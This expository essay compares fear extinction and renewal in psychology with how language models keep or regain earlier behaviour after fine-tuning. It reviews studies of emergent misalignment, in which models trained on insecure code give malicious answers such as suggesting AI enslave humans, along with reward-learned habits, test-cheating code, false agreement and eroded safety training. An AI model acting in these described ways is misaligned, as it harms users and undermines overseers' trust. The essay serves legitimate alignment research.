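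The change had no detectable effect on how well people learned, either at first or during extinction. It seems to have affected whether they used the restaurant to choose between the two things they had learned. This fits the idea that attention makes learning depend on context, but the restaurant also appeared first during the test, so attention then could have produced the result.

In the regular version, people gave the old answer on 18% of the relevant test trials on average, but the 12 people who showed renewal gave it on 68% of trials and the rest did so rarely or never. In a small experiment on remedies, such as the study by Gámez and colleagues with 16 to 19 students in each group, a few more people prone to renewal in one group could look like the effect of a reminder, or hide a real effect.

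### Recordings from inside the brain

Brain recordings offer another way to study why fear returns in some people. *Representational dynamics during extinction of fear memories in the human brain* (2026) describes an experiment with 49 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They saw pictures of three electrical devices. During conditioning, two of the devices came with a loud scream and a fearful face on half of the trials. During extinction, one of those two became safe. The pictures appeared against background videos, and conditioning, extinction and test each used a different set, as in an ABC design.

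The researchers compared patterns of brain activity from one trial to the next. They counted activity as specific to the context if two trials with the same video produced more similar patterns than two trials with different videos. While the patients looked at the devices, the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in controlling responses, showed context-specific activity during extinction but not during conditioning. Bouton's account predicts this if people start using the context once a cue has become ambiguous.

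For the final test, the researchers calculated how closely each patient's temporal lobe activity resembled the activity during conditioning, and subtracted its resemblance to the activity during extinction. A high score meant that the trace of the fear memory was stronger than the trace of extinction. Patients whose prefrontal activity had been more specific to the context during extinction had higher scores for the device that had become safe (rho = 0.57, p = 0.024). The same calculation for the amygdala, a region central to fear, showed no relationship.

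The correlation comes from fewer than 20 patients, because few had electrodes in both necessary regions. The patients' ratings also showed no clear renewal. In the test, they did not rate the device that had become safe as significantly more threatening than the one that had always been safe (p = 0.26). The recordings therefore connect context-specific extinction with the return of a pattern of brain activity, but it remains uncertain whether context-specific extinction is also connected with the return of fear.

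### Widening extinction or helping people recall it

In Bouton's formula, response = *E* − *b* × *I*, *E* is the original association, *I* is the inhibition learned in extinction, and *b* is how strongly the current context activates that inhibition. Extinction therefore removes a response only where *b* is high. Extinction in several contexts and reminders both aim to raise *b* outside the original extinction context. Using several contexts makes the inhibition less specific to one context as it is learned. A reminder leaves it just as specific but helps the learner recall it later. Very long extinction adds no new contexts and no signal at the test, and may instead reduce *E*.

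Varying the contexts of extinction requires nothing further after training, which is useful if nobody knows where the cue will next appear. However, it may not protect against the return of fear everywhere. Hammerman and colleagues found that it protected mice in new boxes but not in the box where they had been shocked, and a patient may well have to go back to the place where a fear began.

A reminder can work in any place, including the original one, as Brooks and Bouton showed in rats, but it has to be present each time. The students who had seen the neon picture on every extinction trial still showed renewal when Gámez and colleagues tested them on a food without the picture.

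## Fine-tuned models that quickly regain earlier behaviour

An animal's old response can return because extinction leaves much of the original learning in place. Language models could show renewal only if fine-tuning also leaves much of what they learned in pretraining in place, since a new prompt can't bring back what has been erased. Researchers have tested for erasure by looking for old abilities inside fine-tuned models and by training the models further to see how quickly the old behaviour returns.

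### An old skill under a new one

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on several tasks with strings of letters. One task was to count how often a given letter appeared, and markers at the start of each string specified which letter to count. In one version, the letter to count was *a* in 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining and *b* in only 0.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to count only *b*.

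In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network that could already count *a* could get the right answer by adding one to that count. Networks with little earlier practice at counting *b* seem to have used this shortcut. They gave good answers on new strings only when the shortcut still worked. Their accuracy at counting *a* also fell sharply, as though they had lost the ability.

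Jain and colleagues call this kind of change a wrapper, a small, local adjustment that turns the output of an old skill into a new answer. If the old skill still worked, removing the wrapper should reveal it, so they searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of *a*. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, removing only 5 to 15 neurons revived the old skill and reduced accuracy at counting *b*.

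They also used probes, simple classifiers that read a piece of information from the activity inside a network. In most versions, probes could still find the number of *a*s in the inner layers of the fine-tuned networks, much as before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning damaged the old skill itself only when a higher learning rate was combined with little earlier practice at counting *b*s.

Jain and colleagues trained the networks to count *a* again after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on *b*. Networks that had practised *b* more before fine-tuning recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A network that had started out counting *b* needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Earlier experience with *a* therefore saved about a third of the training even in the slowest case.

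The shortcut limits how far these results apply to fine-tuning in general. With it, the easiest way for the networks to produce the new answer was to keep counting *a*. The two tasks also did not conflict the way conditioning and extinction do, because the markers always indicated which letter to count.

In a second experiment, which had no such shortcut, Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models in several ways to leave twists out. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a model that had never learned to write them. The fairest comparison is between that model and the two fine-tuned models that began the retraining at the same level. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist.

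| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that had learned twists and then stopped | 12% | 44% and 56% | 81% and 69% | 81% and 75% |
| Model that had never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had learned to write twists before relearned the skill faster than the model that had not, although that model had caught up by 3,000 steps. In the other four versions, the fine-tuned models were still writing twists in 31% to 69% of their stories when retraining began. Their quick recovery is poor evidence that a suppressed skill survives, because fine-tuning had not fully suppressed it.

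Psychologists call faster relearning after apparent forgetting "savings". *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that studies measure savings against different baselines, including the learner's own earlier progress and learners new to the material. The choice of baseline matters because a network with any related experience may learn faster than one without it.

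*Lost but not erased* (2026) controlled more strictly for related experience in speech models. Some models learned German, lost it while learning another language, and then relearned it. They reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned and lost English instead. This modest advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the models' earliest layers, which suggests that those layers had kept traces of German.

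### Behaviour that changes long before knowledge does

How long an old ability survives may depend on how long fine-tuning continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which several interchangeable rules could expand each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of those rules, half of them in the main example. The other rules stopped appearing but were not explicitly penalised, and no new rules were added, so this procedure is closer to extinction than most fine-tuning is.

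Soon, the models almost never used the missing rules when they generated sequences. But when a prompt contained a missing rule, they still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and used it to predict the next symbol about as well as possible. They began to lose this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a transformer trained on text in two languages and then on only one.

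They explain the difference in speed by two separate processes. The fine-tuning data push consistently against using the missing rules, so the models' behaviour changes quickly. The internal knowledge decays because random errors in the weight changes slowly accumulate. If *η* is the learning rate, the two times scale as follows:

time to suppress the behaviour ∝ 1/*η*

time to lose the knowledge ∝ 1/*η*²

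A consistent push moves the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate *η* at each step, so covering a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/*η*. Random changes partly cancel, so the distance they cover grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and covering the same distance takes a number proportional to 1/*η*². Suppression comes from a consistent push and loss of the knowledge from random changes, so with a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression takes ten times as many steps and loss takes a hundred times as many.

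This may be why Jain and colleagues found the old counting skill best preserved at low learning rates. It also means a developer who stops fine-tuning as soon as a model behaves well will probably stop long before the older knowledge is gone. Very long extinction weakened renewal in rats, which is a loose parallel. But the decay that Luo and colleagues describe comes from noise in the weights, and nobody has shown that extinction works the same way.

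### Elasticity and the pull of earlier training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* calls a model's tendency to return to its earlier behaviour "elasticity". Suppose training on a dataset *A* changes model *M*₀ into model *M*₁. The change is elastic if a simple procedure can use a much smaller dataset *B* to bring *M*₁ back to within a small, fixed distance of *M*₀. The paper divides elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a return that is faster the further training has moved the model from that behaviour.

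To test for resistance, the researchers split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. Each copy answered a set of new prompts, and the researchers trained the copies on one another's answers. In forward training, an earlier copy learned from a later copy's answers, and inverse training did the reverse. If fine-tuning stretches a model away from its natural state, inverse training should be easier than forward training.

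The researchers ran 27 comparisons, using three datasets and three models of 7 to 13 billion weights. In all of them, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, was lower in the inverse direction. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, with losses generally between 0.15 and 0.32. However, loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If earlier copies wrote more predictable text, a model could learn it more easily without being pulled back towards pretraining. The earliest copy had already gone through a third of the fine-tuning, so the comparisons did not test a return to the pretrained model itself.

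In the rebound experiments, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Models with more positive training started the negative training with higher positivity scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of the other models. After the rapid initial drop, further negative training had less effect. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models on safe conversation and then on unsafe conversation. A model with a higher score has further to fall, which could explain why its score dropped faster but not why it finished below the others.

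Rebound was also stronger in larger models, across versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It increased with the amount of pretraining, across copies of one model saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. More pretraining should have this effect if pretraining pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour. But the second round of fine-tuning also taught the models to write negative reviews, so a falling score could reflect that training as well as a return to pretrained behaviour.

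Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, partly avoided this problem. They trained models to give safe answers, then trained some of them further on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. These models still became less safe, and faster when their safety examples had been narrow and repetitive. The test was not entirely neutral, because the models had already trained on the same instruction dataset before their safety training. The later training could have revived behaviour from that stage rather than from pretraining.

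The pull can also be towards better behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that models that had learned to behave badly returned to normal after a few steps of training on good examples. Behaviour learned in fine-tuning also left traces after it was reversed. In another experiment, they trained models on one kind of behaviour, reversed it, and then taught the first behaviour again. They began the last stage from copies whose behaviour matched the starting level, so no model had a visible head start. The longer a model had spent on the first stage, the faster it relearned.

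Earlier fine-tuning can therefore survive a reversal, just as pretraining can. This fits Bouton's account, in which extinction and the original conditioning both stay in memory. Elasticity, as a pull towards pretraining, does not explain why two models with the same visible behaviour would relearn a fine-tuned behaviour at different speeds.

### A theorem about size

The theorem in *Language Models Resist Alignment* concerns three datasets. *D*₁ is large and stands for pretraining, *D*₂ is much smaller and stands for safety training, and *D*₃ is a still smaller set of further examples. The theorem uses two ratios:

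*k* = size of *D*₁ ÷ size of *D*₂, which is very large

*l* = size of *D*₃ ÷ size of *D*₂, which is very small

It measures how well a model fits each dataset by how far the model could compress it, since better predictions allow shorter codes. Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the compression scores for *D*₁ and *D*₂. As *D*₃ grows, the theorem gives

d*C*₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* × d*C*₁/d*l*)

Θ means that the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, adding a few new examples changes the score for the safety data roughly 10,000 times as much as the score for the pretraining data, up to that factor.

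The order of the datasets makes no difference, because the probability of a piece of text is an average across all of them, weighted by size:

*p* = (|*D*₁|*p*₁ + |*D*₂|*p*₂ + |*D*₃|*p*₃) ÷ (|*D*₁| + |*D*₂| + |*D*₃|)

Here |*D*₁| is the size of *D*₁, and *p*₁ is the probability of the text in *D*₁. The asymmetry comes entirely from size, so it is not evidence that behaviour has an advantage because it was learned first.

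The direction of the change is also doubtful. The paper treats a rising score as a worse fit, but it defines the score as a constant minus the compression rate, where a lower rate means better compression. By that definition, a rising score means a better fit, so the theorem, taken literally, implies that the new examples improve the fit to both other datasets. Evidence that further training weakens safety therefore has to come from experiments.

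### Safety training that lasts

Some experiments from 2026 suggest that fine-tuned models do not always regain earlier behaviour quickly. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave room for harmful mistakes. For example, one request is to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, but it doesn't include the new dose. One model guessed the dose before Plaut's training but asked the user for it after safety training.

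Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion weights on pairs of better and worse attempts at these tasks, and tested them on tasks they had not trained on. Some models had safety training followed by helpfulness training, and others had the two in reverse order. A separate model scored every attempt for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Plaut calculated how much of the first safety lesson had survived as

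persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

Suppose models score 1.5 for safety after helpfulness training alone and 2.5 after safety training alone. If models trained for safety and then for helpfulness score 2.34, persistence is (2.34 − 1.5) ÷ (2.5 − 1.5), or 84%. A value of 0% would mean that helpfulness training had removed the whole gain in safety.

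When safety training came first, an average of 84% of its gains actually survived helpfulness training at both of the training strengths that Plaut tried. The figure for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. Above 100%, safety rose slightly during helpfulness training. When helpfulness training came first, the share of its gains that survived safety training averaged only 11% at one strength and 4% at the other. Neither average was clearly different from zero.

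This swaps the order of the lessons without changing the context. Safety prevailed in both orders, so something about the lessons themselves seems to have mattered more than their order. If first lessons had a general advantage, helpfulness should have survived when it came first, and if the latest lesson always replaced the earlier one, helpfulness should have replaced safety when it came second.

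The helpfulness training may have been weak. Before Plaut's training, the models already scored between 2.17 and 2.69 for helpfulness but only 1.39 to 1.74 for safety, so safety had much more room to improve. Weak training would neither displace the effects of earlier training nor survive later training. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but cannot rule it out. Plaut also suggests that the two goals may overlap, so that safety training produces behaviour that helpfulness training would change little. For example, a model that asks for a missing dose is both careful and fairly helpful.

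How long a model stays safe may also depend on the kind of safe answer it learns. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared fixed refusals with answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with safe answers, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that received a harmful answer.

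| Model | Safe answers used in training | After safety training | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Specific explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Specific explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Specific explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |

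Specific explanations made every model safer than fixed refusals did, both right after safety training and after the later training on harmless requests. For Qwen, however, the harmful rate rose by more points between the two stages with specific explanations. Because the starting rates differed, a fairer measure is the final rate of safe answers as a share of the rate after safety training. With fixed refusals, that share was about 50% for Qwen, 18% for Mistral and 35% for Llama. With specific explanations, it was 58%, 33% and 61%. The advantage is consistent, but even the best model gave harmful answers to more than half of the test requests after training on harmless ones.

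Zhang and colleagues think that fixed refusals fade because they have little connection with the rest of what a model has learned. In one test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. It could produce either without identifying what was wrong with the request. Specific explanations draw more on a model's existing ability to discuss a subject, so learning them should require smaller changes. They also differ from fixed refusals in length and variety, and the study does not fully separate the effects of these differences.

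The choice of later training data also affects how much safety training survives. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models with existing safety training on different selections of 3,000 examples from a harmless dataset. They measured safety by altering the models' weights in random directions and recording how well safe behaviour held up. The models kept between 62% and 88% of their original score, depending on the selection. Examples that called for moderate changes to the weights preserved more safety than those that called for large ones. The models that lost the most safety also stayed closest to the pretrained models in their predictions, as elasticity would predict.

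How well safety training lasts therefore varies. Plaut's models learned to be careful on the same kind of task later used to train them to be helpful, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed safety training with training on ordinary instructions. The studies also used different training methods and measures, so the gap between 84% and these lower figures has no single obvious cause.

### Why fast relearning differs from renewal

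Reacquisition is the closest parallel in animals to a fine-tuned model quickly regaining old behaviour. It requires further training in the old response, whereas renewal requires only a change of context.

Bouton's formula is response = *E* − *b* × *I*. For a model, *E* is the strength of the older behaviour, *I* is the strength of the fine-tuned correction, and *b* is how strongly the current prompt activates that correction. Renewal happens when a new context lowers *b* while *E* and *I* stay the same, whereas further training changes the weights and so can alter *E* and *I* themselves. Removing neurons can also alter *E* and *I*, more directly.

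A correction could apply in every prompt and still be easy to undo. Suppose that *E* and *I* are both 1 and that *b* is 1 in every context. The old behaviour is absent in chat, code and news articles, and changing the format will not bring it back. But if a few steps of training reduce *I* to 0.5, half of the old behaviour returns everywhere, so the model relearns quickly without showing renewal. Renewal requires some old learning to survive, since nothing can return if *E* is zero, but that survival does not show that renewal will occur.

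Conversely, safety training might withstand a great deal of later training but still fail in an unfamiliar format. Plaut tested models on new tasks, but these came in the same ToolEmu format as the training tasks. The 84% figure therefore measures how well careful behaviour survived another round of training, not whether it would carry over to a different setting.

A researcher could test for renewal directly by fine-tuning one of the story-writing models until it stopped writing twists in response to ordinary requests. The researcher would then put the same requests in an unfamiliar format, such as a computer program that prints a story, without training the model further. If twists returned, the researcher would need to give the same prompts to a model that had never learned to write twists, to check whether the format itself encouraged them.

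## Narrow fine-tuning that spreads to unrelated prompts

Behaviour that a model learns late, and in only one kind of prompt, can spread to other prompts, so second-learned behaviour is not always tied to its context. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned finished chat models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

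### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. The users never asked for the flaws, and the answers never mentioned them. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned and original models open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, a news summary of the *Nature* paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of its answers suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

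Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on the plain questions, so the effect requires more than training on code or on insecure answers. It seems to depend on what an answer implies about the assistant, since an assistant that gives a teacher insecure code on request is being helpful, unlike one that slips it to an unsuspecting user.

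The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after insecure code and 0.2% after secure code. The effect also varied by question. On a 100-point alignment scale, the insecure-code model scored 32 points lower than the secure-code model when a user offered to grant it a wish, but only 2 points lower when a user complained about her husband.

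Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 models with publicly available weights, most of them twice. They asked each model to complete 240 unfinished sentences and scored the results from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the models scored after training on insecure code than on secure code, with statistically significant differences in bold.

| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
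|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | **3.06** | **4.42** |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | **1.02** | **1.21** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | **2.06** |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | **2.29** |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | **1.00** |

The other seven models showed no significant increase in misalignment. Larger models were more susceptible, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports lower alignment after fine-tuning on insecure code in four large models, including GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment is therefore less common than its reputation suggests. It is still a problem for the simple version of the asymmetry, which doesn't explain why training on code would affect answers to a question about wishes.

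Models may be able to learn the narrow task without the spread. In the seven runs with significant misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill before the misalignment became detectable. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long. But they counted a model as safe whenever its difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, so small increases in misalignment could have begun earlier.

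### Whether safety training had been holding the behaviour back

The asymmetry between first-learned and later-learned behaviour could still hold if the model learned to give malicious answers before it was trained on insecure code. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code weakens earlier alignment training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. If so, the malicious answers come from pretraining, and emergent misalignment is evidence that first-learned behaviour survives later training. Its closest parallel in animals would be reinstatement, because it follows new experience and not a change of context.

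Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version after further training on insecure code. Each was given the same prewritten answer to the question about a wish, in which the assistant wanted to kill people who were dangerous to it. The pretrained and insecure-code models assigned this text similarly high probabilities, and the instruction-trained model assigned it a lower one. Giordani reports the same pattern in other examples. However, a pretrained model has learned to predict many kinds of writer, including villains, so it can assign a high probability to a malicious sentence once most of it has been supplied, without being likely to write one itself.

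A more direct test is to train a model that never had the safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a "helpful-only" GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed refusals from its training data and rewarded it for answering every request. If training on insecure code or bad advice merely released behaviour that safety training had suppressed, it should have had little effect on a model with nothing suppressed.

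Wang and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any subject made ordinary GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The helpful-only model became misaligned to a similar degree. Its 7% misalignment score before this training came only from failures in a few areas, such as harmful advice to vulnerable users, and it showed broad malice only after training on wrong answers.

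This rules out refusal training as the main thing suppressing the behaviour. It doesn't rule out the other training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, because the helpful-only model still had that. The two models marked "Base" in the table above are a stricter test because they had only been pretrained. In one of its two runs, each became significantly more misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. This evidence is inconsistent, but a return to pretrained behaviour can't explain why a pretrained model would change.

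Safety training made a difference when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards some of the model's own answers. They rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model's tendencies matter more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it writes itself.

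Wang and colleagues also looked inside GPT-4o for the source of the broad change. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features, and trained it on activity produced by pretraining text. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They called it a "toxic persona" feature, where a persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can adopt. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

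A narrow lesson could spread through the many characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A character who gives bad advice about cars would probably also give bad advice about money, so if fine-tuning makes that character more likely, the model's answers on many subjects would change together. The character dates from pretraining, so part of Giordani's argument still holds. But the pretrained model did not normally answer as that character, so fine-tuning seems to have selected one of its many possible behaviours instead of restoring its usual one.

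### Weaker effects further from the training data

Even emergent misalignment fades as prompts become less like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average on the fine-tuning prompts. They then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for malice.

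Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data drew less malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. Li and colleagues report the best result from any layer of each network, which inflates the figure, though many other layers showed the same pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activity recorded before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well a model would behave on particular prompts afterwards.

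The format of the training data affected how far misalignment spread, even when the content stayed the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions, for example, and insecure code as casual advice about programming. On average, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. The test questions were conversational, so they were more like the advice versions than the code versions. The insecure-code result in *Nature* may therefore understate how far misalignment would have spread if the models had learned the same behaviour from conversational data.

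Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning installs an evil persona. When they prompted a model to be evil, its malice did not decrease as questions became less similar to any training set. They also found that fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice caused similar internal changes (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), while the changes caused by bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). These comparisons are good evidence against a single evil persona that explains every case. The result from the evil prompt is weaker evidence, because the prompt explicitly applies to every question, whereas fine-tuning could make a persona more likely in some settings than in others.

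In some experiments the misalignment barely appeared outside its training context. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes training a model to continue lists of numbers that included ones with bad associations, such as 666. The misalignment appeared when test questions were formatted similarly to the number lists. The control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues found almost no misalignment in GPT-4.1 on plain questions after this training, but 7.1% when they wrapped the questions in a similar request for class materials. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed close to zero in both cases. GPT-4o showed only 0.3%, so the effect varies between models.

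Dubiński and colleagues also used part of the subject matter as the cue separating harmful from harmless training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The misalignment still spread well beyond recipes, but only to prompts that shared a theme with the harmful recipes.

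### Goblins in ChatGPT

In a commercial case, by contrast, a habit spread beyond the context meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the company's account of why its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was most common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

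The cause was a reward that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

A habit can grow by the same proportion under different prompts and still be much more common under one of them. If it grows from 1% to 5% of answers under one prompt and from 0.01% to 0.05% under others, it has grown fivefold in both cases but is still 100 times as common under the first. By OpenAI's figures, mentions of goblins were about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy conversations as elsewhere, so the habit spread but remained strongly tied to its context.

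Later training spread the habit of mentioning goblins further. OpenAI used answers written by its models as fine-tuning data, and some of them mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy prompt. This is weak evidence of how far a trained habit generalises by itself, because the reused answers could have taught it directly in other contexts. The increase in mentions without the prompt during the original reward training is better evidence.

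### The persona hierarchy model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, try to predict when a fine-tuned habit will spread to unrelated prompts. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. A system prompt can add a local persona, such as an angel or a journalist. Fine-tuning under a prompt close to the default should change the default persona, so that the habit spreads widely, while fine-tuning under a prompt far from the default should mainly change the local persona, and the habit should stay with it.

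To measure how far a behaviour spreads, Zhao and colleagues define

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A habit that appears in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under other prompts has a narrowness of 50 percentage points. The other prompts contain no explicit request for the habit. Zhao and colleagues also measure how far a prompt is from the default, which has no added instructions. They place the prompt before 10,000 passages of web text and average the activity in the model's middle layers, then do the same for the default and compare the directions of the two averages. A distance of 0 means the directions are identical.

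Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong sums, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each model on each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. A prompt's distance from the default, measured before fine-tuning, correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Distance therefore leaves roughly half the variation unexplained for Qwen and roughly two thirds for Llama. Zhao and colleagues say it predicts which prompts will confine a behaviour better than others, but not how far the behaviour will spread.

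They also tried changing the distance. They first trained models to respond to web text under one prompt as they normally would under the default, then taught the target behaviour under that prompt. The table shows the effect for a "playful mentor", whose prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The last row is a control in which the first stage made two unrelated personas more alike.

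| First stage | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: false agreement | Narrowness: test cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor made like default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated personas made alike | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the mentor closer to the default made all three behaviours spread more, which is better evidence than a correlation. The effect varied greatly in size. The distance between the mentor and the default fell by 94%, but the goblin habit became only 17% less narrow. False agreement also spread more after the control, so some of its increase may come from extra training of any kind.

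The first row weakens the comparison with ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin behaviour under nearly the same persona as OpenAI's, and it stayed almost entirely within that persona. OpenAI's models were far larger, learned from rewards and had been through much more training, any of which could explain the difference. Earlier training under the default prompt does seem to affect how far a behaviour spreads. When Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin behaviour under that prompt first and then taught false agreement under other prompts, the narrowness of false agreement fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

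These results also fit a simpler explanation, that a lesson spreads to contexts similar to the one where the model learned it. A prompt close to the default may simply resemble most of the test prompts. The two explanations differ when two unusual prompts resemble each other but are both far from the default. The persona hierarchy model predicts that a habit learned under one will mostly stay there, while the simpler explanation predicts that it will spread to the other. Zhao and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also tested only fixed system prompts, so their results don't show whether the same pattern holds when context comes from a document or earlier conversation.

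### When a cue keeps a lesson local

A habit trained under one unusual prompt can be almost absent elsewhere, so emergent misalignment can't mean that late learning in language models is never much tied to its context. The results fit better with the view that late learning spreads when it changes something many contexts share, and stays local when a cue separates its context from the rest. However, a cue can be present throughout training and still do little to separate that context from others.

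In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned models only on harmful advice. Every request ended with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. Zhao and colleagues instead put a cue in the system prompt of every example, using a random code, a future date, a session number or an unusual persona. Both studies included versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the table gives the percentage of that model's answers to general questions that were misaligned.

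| Study | Harmful advice | Cue in training | With cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena | Medicine | Tags around the answer | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Saxena | Sport | Tags around the answer | 8.75% | 1.25% |
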